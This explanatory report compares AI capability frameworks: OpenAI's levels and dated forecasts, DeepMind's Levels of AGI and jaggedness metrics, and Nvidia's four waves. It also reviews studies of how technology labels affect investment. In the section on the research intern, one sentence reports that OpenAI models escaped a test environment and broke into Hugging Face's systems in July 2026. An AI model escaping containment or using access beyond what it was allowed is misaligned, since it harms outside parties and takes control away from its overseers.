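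Agents and innovators were always the most likely pair of levels to arrive together, because in some subjects an innovator doesn't need to be much of an agent. Mathematics requires no physical work, and OpenAI's October model mostly needed only a single prompt. A chemist has to order materials, run experiments over weeks and react to what goes wrong, so an AI chemist would have to be a good agent first. The levels may well arrive in order in laboratory sciences but out of order in theoretical subjects.

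### Altman's three years

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman assigned a year to each of three steps. He wrote that 2025 had seen agents that could do real cognitive work, that 2026 would "likely" see systems that could figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" see robots that could do tasks in the real world. The first two steps correspond to Levels 3 and 4, though he did not use the level numbers.

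The first step described what had already happened when he published it, particularly in computer code, so it doesn't count as a forecast. OpenAI's chief product officer did make a related forecast in advance, saying in autumn 2024 that agents would reach the mainstream in 2025. The presenter of the transcribed video thought it would take a little longer, since he would not trust an o1 agent with his credit card unless it was 99.99% accurate. Programmers did take up agents widely in 2025, but Gartner's 2026 survey found that only 17% of organisations had deployed them, so the presenter was closer to right about everyone else.

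Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 had come true by October of that year. If "novel insights" is read loosely, the forecast was late, because AlphaEvolve had found its multiplication method the month before he wrote. The October results match what he seems to have meant far better, and he got the year right at a time when most published AI results in mathematics still came from systems built for one kind of problem.

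The prediction about robots cannot be judged yet because 2027 has not started. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, called the sequence a bold prediction, with the caveats that Altman wrote "may" and that much depends on what the terms mean. Industrial robots have done tasks in the real world for decades, and Waymo's cars carry passengers every day. Altman presumably had a general-purpose machine in mind, since his essay said robots were "not yet walking the streets" and then discussed humanoid ones. A fair test would be whether, by the end of 2027, a customer can buy a robot that does several different household or factory jobs without a remote operator, because any weaker test was already met when he wrote.

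### The research intern

On 28 October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two more goals in a livestream: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as calling the first goal "plausible", while The Information described Pachocki's statement as a very specific prediction.

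The dated milestones improve on the levels in one respect, because readers can check whether OpenAI met them on time. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said he wanted to build the researcher and define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". The definition of an intern was still vague, though. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Pachocki as saying that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", which does little to define it.

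On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its "research intern" goal, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most of the evidence was about use. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. Agents' success rates rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. Attendance fell at the office hours some teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

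Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI graded itself against its own goal and definition, using internal measurements that outsiders cannot check. That is correct, and it matters most for the definition, which OpenAI published with the announcement. The figure on human interventions also covers only tasks of four to eight hours, well short of "a few days". Gear Live's argument that the interventions count against the claim is weaker, since interns normally need managers and OpenAI's definition included human direction. METR's figure of 27 hours comes from outside the company and makes the few-days claim believable for tasks with checkable answers.

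On balance, OpenAI delivered the intern on time, whereas companies have rarely met their dates for self-driving cars. It helps that OpenAI both set the date and did the work. Its target is a plan, like the chip roadmap, and staff who know that the chief executive has promised something for September have a reason to have it ready by then.

It is not yet known whether OpenAI will meet its March 2028 target, and the company says only that it is making "strong progress". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, interprets the goal as an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. That is much further from an intern than the names suggest, because it requires deciding what to work on, which is the part of research that agents now do least. The date could also slip for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. In July 2026, after its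 models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement, and that it will slow down or stop if it has to.

| Claim | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at doctoral level | Mid-2024 | About the end of 2025 | Met early |
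| Agents that do real cognitive work | June 2025 | 2025 | Already true when Altman wrote it |
| Systems that figure out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Met, mainly in mathematics |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 | Undecided |
| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by a definition published with the result |
| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Undecided |

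OpenAI has missed none of its six dated claims so far, which is a better record than the carmakers had. Two are still open, though, and those would be the hardest to meet.

### What became of the levels

OpenAI's leaders seem to have stopped using the levels in public. Altman had offered them in 2024 as a replacement for the word AGI, but in 2025 he talked about target years and AI research interns, and in July 2026 about the "singularity", a term for runaway technological change. When OpenAI launched Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and did not say which level the model had reached. The company also leaves the levels out of its account of its research agents. Its staff may still use them internally. The name of one level, "agents", is widely used, but the word was common in AI long before 2024.

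Brockman's remark also shows how little the scale had settled. The Decoder had matched Level 5 to the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, although people were still making all its large decisions. OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*). Goldman had asked in 2024 whether AGI was Level 4, Level 5 or some Level 6, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have answered.

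The levels were part of OpenAI's pitch in 2024. The company planned to show them to investors, and in September Altman went through all five at T-Mobile's Capital Markets Day, an event for T-Mobile's shareholders and analysts. At DevDay on 1 October, he announced that OpenAI had reached Level 2. The next day OpenAI closed what was then the largest venture capital deal ever, raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Decoder's report on the round described agents, the next level, as the new growth engine.

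It is much harder to show that the numbered levels helped OpenAI raise money. ChatGPT had more than 250 million weekly users and a reported 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and the New York Times expected OpenAI's revenue to reach almost $12 billion the following year. Those figures would have interested investors without a scale. The funding conditions that reporters described did not concern the levels. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years, and OpenAI asked them not to fund its rivals. OpenAI announced the 2025 milestones in the same livestream as a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. An automated researcher is a good reason to want that much computing, but no single forecast could explain spending plans that large.

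Declaring AGI, by contrast, once had contractual consequences. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft had rights only to technology that came before AGI. The presenter of the transcribed video suspected that this clause had encouraged OpenAI to set the bar as high as Level 5. Goldman thought that OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI, which fits the contract better. Reaching a level could not have triggered the clause in any case. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, which seems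 to have ended the clause. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, declaring AGI no longer affected what either company owed the other.

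## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and Nvidia's waves of AI

OpenAI's levels rank every AI system on a single scale. Eight months before they appeared, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a grid meant to settle arguments about what "AGI" means. *Position*, usually called "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates systems separately on how well they do a task and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, describes AI as arriving in a sequence of four waves in his keynote talks, which are sales presentations.

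### A grid instead of a ladder

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. For example, a program's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional.

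| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online workers doing small tasks for a program |
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a program from 1971 that followed typed commands about toy blocks | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
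| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The order of the levels is true by definition for any single task, but the grid implies no order across tasks. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 14 years before Siri reached iPhones at a lower level and 25 years before ChatGPT reached the lowest level of the general column. These dates don't contradict the grid, because it contains no pair of stages whose order events could prove wrong. For the same reason, it did not predict which box would fill next.

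The paper comes close to predicting an order in its separate scale of autonomy, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher autonomy possible, but designers can choose less. For example, a chess program that no human can beat may serve as a sparring partner. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical only with Exceptional general AI or superintelligence. Driverless taxis look like a counterexample, since the paper classes even a fully self-driving car as narrow AI, and Waymo's cars had carried the public with nobody at the wheel since 2020. The prediction could be defended on the grounds that the top level also requires judgement about when to consult people. Waymo's cars do get help from staff, so the case is arguable.

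*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify such systems, reports the objection that the Levels of AGI grid allows only "narrow" and "general", with nothing in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed grading generality in five steps as well. That would help classify a system that is excellent at law, tax and accounting but cannot read a map, though it would also add a second set of thresholds that people could dispute.

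Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging. Today's models prove research-level theorems, so they would rank far higher in mathematics, but the paper gives no way to test whether they are Competent overall. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, and they specify only that the share of tasks a system must pass should be very high and probably less than 100%.

### Scoring a jagged system

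The missing share matters because AI's abilities are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants that introduced the term "jagged technological frontier". On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem that looked similar but lay outside its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Gans argues that a model can be good on average and still hard to use, because users cannot tell where it will fail.

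Part of the unevenness may come from how networks learn. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an artificial task with two layers. One layer computes five sums from a board of records, and the other uses a category based on one of those sums to set the odds for the next board. Networks trained on the second layer learned only a patchy version of the first, which explained some of their later mistakes. The task is tiny, so the result is only a hint about large models.

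*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by DeepMind researchers, proposes a way to measure jaggedness. It takes a model's score on a task, subtracts the human average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. For example, on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school pupils, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above average and in about the top 3% of people. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which put it in about the bottom 16%.

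The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these adjusted scores. With only two tests, it equals half the gap between the two scores, so Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, gets 0.91, because its puzzle score rose to 75% while its mathematics score rose only a little. The 2026 paper interprets this drop as a model becoming smoother. But a perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above average, and Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29. The index was therefore almost bound to fall as the models improved, and a harder mathematics test might have shown a different trend.

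In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, following a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human ability tests.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
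| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

How close GPT-5 came depends on how one combines the rows. Adding them up gives 57%. If a system must score at least five in most domains, GPT-5 misses narrowly, with exactly five out of ten. If it must do so in every domain, it fails badly, because it stored no new long-term memories at all. All three rules are reasonable, and each would give "human-level AI" a different arrival date. (The zero reflects how these models work, since they stop learning once training ends and otherwise keep only what is in front of them.)

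Both models are now old, and low scores can rise quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a best score of 24% in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzles. The competition limited how much computing power entrants could use. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

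Morris and colleagues now describe a system's level of AGI as a floor, with some abilities spiking above it. They think spikes in a few areas could transform parts of society long before the floor reaches human level. That is sensible, and it makes the level a poor guide to when the effects will arrive. They also accept that this unevenness may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might fix its own weaknesses.

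### Who sets the test

DeepMind published a plan for the missing tests, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An evaluator would give a system tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and plot where the system falls among them. The result is a profile of ten positions, so the system doesn't have to be assigned a single level.

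The plan changes the comparison group. In 2023 a system had to match the median adult who had the skill, but the baseline proposed in 2026 is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The median adult cannot write a working program, so a coding task would be far easier to pass against the new baseline. Burnell and colleagues reasonably want to test general faculties more than trades. Their plan is also stricter in one way, because a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would show that a system lacks human generality, whereas the 2023 grid required a system to meet the standard on only most tasks. A claim that a system has reached "human level" by DeepMind's standards therefore needs to specify the year of those standards.

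They also favour testing the whole system, including its tools, and admit that the result then depends on the software around the model. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzles, with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They asked for private test questions and an independent party to check the tasks and results. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle to build the tests. Outsiders can write the questions, but Google owns Kaggle and so still runs the site.

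In a June 2026 critique comparing ways of defining AGI, Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration at a Mexican university, gives DeepMind's 2023 grid high marks for taking generality seriously and for being explicit about autonomy. The grid gets middling marks for testability because it describes what a test should look like without supplying one. The critique's main complaint is that DeepMind wrote the levels and also builds systems that would be graded, while the choice of benchmarks, the certification of a level and any later revision all remain tied to the company. Aguilera Briones calls this a fact about governance, not evidence that DeepMind had a strategic motive for rating the chatbots "Emerging". The scores are weaker evidence than the complaint, since one person chose the definitions and marked them all, whereas it is easy to check who controls the levels.

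The independent checks that Burnell and colleagues asked for would address much of the complaint if DeepMind adopts them. OpenAI, by contrast, published the definition of its research intern and the verdict on the same day.

### Huang's four waves

Huang's sequence took shape over about two years, and Nvidia has reworded it several times since.

| Date | Event | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ITF World, Antwerp | The next wave is "embodied AI" |
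| June 2024 | Computex, Taipei | The next wave is "physical AI" |
| January 2025 | CES, Las Vegas | Perception, generative, agentic and physical AI in one series |
| March 2025 | GTC, San Jose | The physical wave is "already happening" |
| March 2026 | GTC, San Jose | Inference, reasoning, agents and physical AI |
| October 2026 | GTC, Berlin | AI factories, then agents, then robots |
| December 2026 | GTC, Washington | "Super intelligence (SI)" |

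Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* transcribes the fullest version, a talk from March 2025. Perception AI, meaning computer vision and speech recognition, began about a decade earlier. Generative AI, which turns text into images or amino acids into proteins, had taken up the previous five years. Agentic AI could reason, plan and use tools. Physical AI would understand friction, inertia, and cause and effect, which would make robots possible. Huang was open about the commercial purpose, saying that each wave "opens up new market opportunities for all of us". He called them phases as well as waves, and Newsday reported that AI had "graduated" from one to the next, so listeners took the series as an order.

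Later versions of Nvidia's waves blur the boundaries between them. James (2026), in *Jensen Huang says 'every edge device will become autonomous'*, reports that at Computex in June 2026 Huang described a single pattern for agents across cloud computers, PCs, cars and humanoid robots, which makes a robot an agent with a body. By December, Nvidia had a new organising term, "super intelligence" (SI). 박 (2026), in *트럼프가 강조한 '초지능' 띄우는 엔비디아…젠슨 황은 美 의회로*, links Nvidia's use of it to an order that President Trump signed in September to replace the term AI with SI. Nvidia's invitation to a Washington event used both terms, listing sessions on physical AI under the heading of SI.

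### Taxis before agents

Perception and generative AI were already in wide use when Huang put the four waves together, so he was labeling them in retrospect. The only prediction left to check is that agents would come before physical AI.

Judging by self-driving cars, physical AI, the last of Nvidia's waves, arrived more than two years before agentic AI. Nvidia counts these cars as physical AI, and Huang has predicted that they will be the first robotics industry worth trillions of dollars. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in October 2020, whereas ChatGPT could not act through other software until spring 2023. Most organisations still had no agents in 2026.

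The order of Nvidia's waves would be right so far if physical AI means a general-purpose robot that can work in a place nobody prepared for it. Agents that can work for hours now exist, and such a robot is not yet in common use. But one correctly ordered pair of waves is weak evidence that the series predicts well.

Huang's account of what drives a wave helps to explain the taxis. In March 2025 he gave three conditions: enough data to learn from, a way to train without people in the loop, and a method that keeps improving as computing grows. Driving met the first unusually early because companies could record millions of miles of it on public roads. Language models had the web. Nobody has a comparable record of hands folding laundry, which is why Nvidia sells simulators that generate artificial practice for robots. By these conditions, the order in which AI takes on jobs depends on how much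 data each job has, so physical jobs need not all come last.

### The "ChatGPT moment" for robots

At CES in January 2025 Huang said the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was "just around the corner". A year later Nvidia announced that the moment for physical AI "is here", in a press release about software for self-driving cars.

For cars the claim was reasonable, though several years late as news, since Waymo was already running a robotaxi business.

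General robots are much further behind. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Factories installed 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, most of them arms that repeat set movements and don't need physical AI. Full counts for 2026 will not be available until next year, but even if humanoid shipments grew fivefold, they would equal only about an eighth of the industrial robots installed in 2024.

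Shipments are also a poor measure of useful work, since many of these machines go to laboratories and showrooms. In one of the better-documented jobs, robots from the start-up Figure spent much of 2025 at BMW's factory in South Carolina doing a single useful task, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid, and said its staff could steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

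Huang's defenders can say that he meant a breakthrough in software, and that robots will spread more slowly than a website because each one has to be built. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, which no machine could match. But people knew that ChatGPT was different because they could try it on problems of their own choosing, and the public has not been able to do that with a general robot. 网易科技's *从GPU到机器人，英伟达正在押注AI的下半场* (2026) reports that Huang ended his Berlin talk on 21 October 2026 with a group of small duck-shaped robots that walked and sensed their surroundings. This was a demonstration, so his claim about general robotics remains unproven almost two years after he made it.

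### Orders, revenue and robots

Nvidia has something to sell at every stage.

| Wave | Main products |
|---|---|
| Perception | Graphics chips, and CUDA, the software for programming them |
| Generative | Data-centre chips such as Hopper |
| Agentic | The newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, and open models for building agents |
| Physical | Simulators, ready-made robot models, computers that go inside cars and robots, and more data-centre chips |

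杨 (2026), in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*, reports that in December Nvidia announced a design for orbital data centres, which are not yet in operation, and a partnership with the chip maker Cerebras to run agents faster.

Huang also argues that each wave needs more computing than the last. In March 2025 he said that reasoning and agents required "easily" 100 times as much as people had expected a year before. He said a reasoning model produces ten times as many tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) and has to produce them ten times faster so that users don't lose patience. But producing ten times the tokens in the same waiting time is only ten times the work. To reach 100, each token must also take about ten times as much computing, because the model is bigger or the chips run less efficiently at high speed. Both happen, but Huang's company sells the chips, so he has no reason to choose the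 low estimate.

He was right about the direction. Nvidia's revenue was $5.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, and $57 billion in the same quarter of 2025. It then doubled to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

This growth supports a more favorable reading of the waves, that Huang is mostly describing orders he can already see. In the March 2025 talk he showed that the four largest cloud companies were buying far more Blackwell chips in Blackwell's first year than they had bought Hopper chips in Hopper's best year. NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025) attributed the demand to reasoning and agentic AI. That October Huang spoke of $500 billion in orders and expected demand through 2026, and the following March he raised the figure to "at least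 $1 trillion" by 2027, as ChainCatcher reported. Nvidia's sales have kept pace so far. A supplier whose customers order a year or more ahead has better information than most forecasters, and Huang probably had that advantage when he predicted agents.

Nvidia's sales give much less support to its prediction of a physical AI wave. Sales of chips for cars and robots rose from $251 million in the October quarter of 2022 to $592 million in the same quarter of 2025, but their share of revenue fell from about 4% to 1%. These figures exclude the data-centre chips that carmakers and robot companies buy for training. Nvidia forecast about $5 billion for its whole car business, including training, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, which would have been little more than 2% of revenue.

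Investors have been keener on robots than customers have. They valued the robot start-up Figure at $2.6 billion in February 2024 and $39 billion in September 2025, and Nvidia took part in both rounds. Nvidia is therefore one of the investors backing its own forecast for robots, and it stands to sell more chips if the start-ups it funds grow.

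## Whether technology labels move investment

Nvidia's chip sales grew as it talked more about AI waves, and web3 funding grew as the term became more common. This doesn't show that the labels brought in the money, because progress in a technology both attracts investors and gives people a reason to name it. Labels and investment would rise together even if investors ignored the labels. To isolate a label's effect, researchers look for cases where the label changed but the technology did not.

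Company name changes come close to testing the effect of a label alone. Academics generally treat a new name as cosmetic, according to Rau, a finance professor who has co-written three papers on the subject, so it should not change what the company is worth. Researchers test this with an event study, which subtracts the return they would have expected, given the market as a whole, from the share's actual return around the announcement. If a share rises 12% on a day when it was expected to rise 2%, the "abnormal" return is 10%. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over several days and average them across companies.

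### Adding and removing ".com"

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), the best-known event study of this kind, examined 95 companies that took internet names in 1998 and 1999. It found abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot. The gains did not fade afterwards, and Cooper and his co-authors called them permanent.

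Calling the gain permanent is too strong, because the Nasdaq did not peak until March 2000 and a gain that lasts through a boom may not survive the crash. The companies were also unusual. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, points out in *Name changes as a bubble symptom* that almost all of them traded over the counter, not on a major exchange. Few people trade such shares, so a modest number of orders can move the price a lot.

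After the crash, companies began to drop ".com" from their names. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005), in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn*, found that these companies' shares also rose, by about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement. If adding the label raised share prices in 1999 and removing it raised them two or three years later, investors were probably responding to fashion. But some of these companies may also have been leaving a failing business, which would be good news regardless of the name.

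Renaming a company does not generally raise its share price. *What's in a Name?*, a study of 107 Australian companies that changed their names between 1995 and 1999, found some evidence of negative returns, especially after major changes.

### When only the name matters

Lamont raises the obvious objection to these studies, that a company with a new name usually has a new strategy too, and the market might reasonably have valued the new strategy more highly. He answers it with cases of mistaken identity. In January 2026, when the territory of Greenland was in the news, shares in Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery maker based in New Jersey, jumped 24%. In late 2024, several companies with "quantum" in their names made huge gains although they had nothing to do with quantum computing. These companies had announced no new strategy, so the name is the only plausible cause.

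There is also historical evidence that names affect where people keep their money. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, German-sounding names became unpopular, and most American banks with such names changed them. *Banking on a Corporate Rebrand* reports that the few that kept their names lost deposits, assets and market share compared with other banks. Because the war was unrelated to how well each bank was run, this is better evidence of cause than most studies of technology names. However, the banks chose whether to change their names, so those that kept them may have differed in other ways.

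### Blockchain in 2017

In December 2017 the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea Corp. renamed itself Long Blockchain. Its shares rose almost 300% according to Lamont, or almost 400% in a day according to Brown (2026) in *A rose ai by any other name*. The company said it was in the early stages of evaluating blockchain opportunities and would keep making iced tea. Nasdaq, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the FBI all investigated, and by 2021 the shares had been delisted.

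Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019), in *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, looked for the same effect in a larger group. They searched the reports that American companies must file about important events and found 736 reports that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency. For 82 companies with enough data, they used the first such report to classify each company as "speculative" if it had only vague plans, or "existing" if it had a product, an acquisition or some other real commitment. The speculative companies' shares rose over the first seven days and lost most of the gain within 30. The gains were larger when the price of bitcoin was rising. Shares in the existing companies hardly moved.

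*Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* found that shares rose about 13% on the first news of a company's blockchain investment and then fell back over three months, but that companies with credible investments gained more and kept most or all of the gain. This seems to conflict with the 2019 paper, probably because the two studies measured reactions at different times. The first measured the reaction to the first public news. In the 2019 paper, the existing companies had often told investors about their projects before filing a report, as its co-authors suggest in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019). Together, the studies suggest that a label alone raises a share price for about a month and that a real project can raise it for longer.

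### AI names and AI talk

Lamont counted 33 companies on major American exchanges that took AI-themed names between 2023 and April 2026. As far as he knew, most had no dramatic jump in price. The exceptions came in April 2026. Allbirds, a struggling shoe company, announced that it would become NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day. Fortune (2026) noted that it had no AI products, no experience in the field and no staff who had ever bought AI chips. The rise took its market value from $22 million to $148 million, compared with Nvidia's $4.8 trillion. Brown wrote two weeks later that the gain had faded.

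In *AI Rebrands*, Farran (2026) found a bigger effect among 28 American companies that had adopted AI names or strategies since 2023. At their peaks they were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, a rise of 106%. By July 2026 they had lost more than half of that gain, and seven were worth less than before the change. The 106% is an exaggeration, because Farran measured each company at its highest point, and almost any volatile share shows a large gain by that method. He also did not subtract the general rise in AI shares. Some of the companies, such as former cryptocurrency miners that now run data centres, had really changed their business.

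Most companies that want to be associated with AI talk about it rather than change their names. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 American companies outside the technology industry said about AI on their quarterly calls with investors, from 2016 to 2024, with what they did. Li used a language model to pick out statements about each company's own AI projects, and measured action by the share of employees whose job descriptions involved AI, which predicted later AI patents well. Companies that talked more about AI also hired more AI staff, but mainly because large, rich companies did both. When a given company started talking more about AI, it did not go on to hire more AI staff, although before 2019 it had.

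In updated results from January 2026, Li reports that a company whose AI talk was one standard deviation higher gained about 0.2% over the three days around the call, but within a year the gain had become a 1.9% loss. AI hiring had no immediate effect on the share price, but an equivalent increase in hiring was associated with a 9.3% gain over 12 months. The loss from AI talk depends on the method, because the update counts talk about plans, while the 2025 version counted talk about current projects. The earlier version found that AI talk was associated with modest gains for up to a year, and that investors turned against only the companies that talked without hiring.

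| Study | What companies did | First reaction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau | Added ".com", 1998–99 | +74% over 10 days | No reversal found |
| Cooper, Khorana and colleagues | Removed ".com" after the crash | +64% over 60 days | Not measured here |
| Cheng and colleagues | First mentioned blockchain, mostly 2017–18 | Gain over 7 days if speculative | Mostly gone within 30 days |
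| *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* | Invested in blockchain | +13% | Gone in three months unless credible |
| Li | Talked more about AI, 2016–24 | +0.2% over 3 days | −1.9% within a year |

Li's effect is much smaller than the others partly because it measures extra talk, a much weaker signal than a new name, and partly because the companies are larger. Kurter and Bhatti's *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* examined 138 announcements made between 2019 and 2023 by 53 of Britain's 100 largest listed companies and found a small gain that was not statistically significant. AI talk is estimated to inflate share prices for longer than blockchain talk. *Speculation in the Age of AI* estimates about nine months, and *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, estimates up to 180 days.

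### From a higher share price to new money

A higher share price gives a company money to invest only if it sells new shares, so the most useful result in Li's update concerns companies that were about to do so. On calls held within a week of a share offering, they talked much more about AI without hiring more AI staff, and the share-price gain from that talk was about seven times as large as at other times. This is decent evidence that executives use the AI label to raise money and that it works.

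Professional investors seem harder to fool. Li found that funds specialising in AI were more likely to hold companies that hired AI staff, and that companies that talked about AI lost most of the small benefit of doing so if they then went a year without any AI staff. General funds were slower to distinguish companies that hired AI staff from those that only talked about AI.

Private start-ups have no share price to study, but enforcement cases show that some founders expected the AI label to attract investors. In June 2024 the SEC charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million by lying about the company's customers, revenue and use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, whose shopping app Nate had raised more than $42 million. He had told investors that AI completed the app's purchases.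 According to prosecutors, workers in the Philippines did most of them by hand, and the true automation rate was effectively zero.

The regulator has also acted against companies whose AI was not entirely made up. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. In January 2025 Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through restaurant orders, settled charges that it had concealed how much the system relied on people.

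These cases are good evidence that founders expected the AI label to help, and investors did invest, but they are weaker evidence of how much the label added. Raz allegedly invented customers too, which would have impressed investors in any industry, and Saniger claimed to have a specific product that would have been valuable if it had existed. The SEC also brings only the cases it can prove, so these cases leave out honest companies that gained from the same label.

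### Promises that become requirements

Sociologists of technology have a broader theory of how talk about the future attracts money, which Harro van Lente developed in *Promising Technology* (1993). Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente brought this line of work together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006).

In their account, researchers first promise that a technology will be able to do something. If enough people repeat the promise, governments and companies put it on their agendas and set aside money for it. These sponsors then turn the promise into targets that researchers must meet to keep the money. Rivals join in even if they have doubts, because staying out would hurt them if the promise came true. The results lead to new promises, and the process starts again.

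A label can start this process by making separate work look like one field. Van Lente and Arie Rip described an example in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). Researchers in the Netherlands had worked on various kinds of filter for different purposes. Once they and their sponsors began to speak of "membrane technology", the field gained its own programmes and funding.

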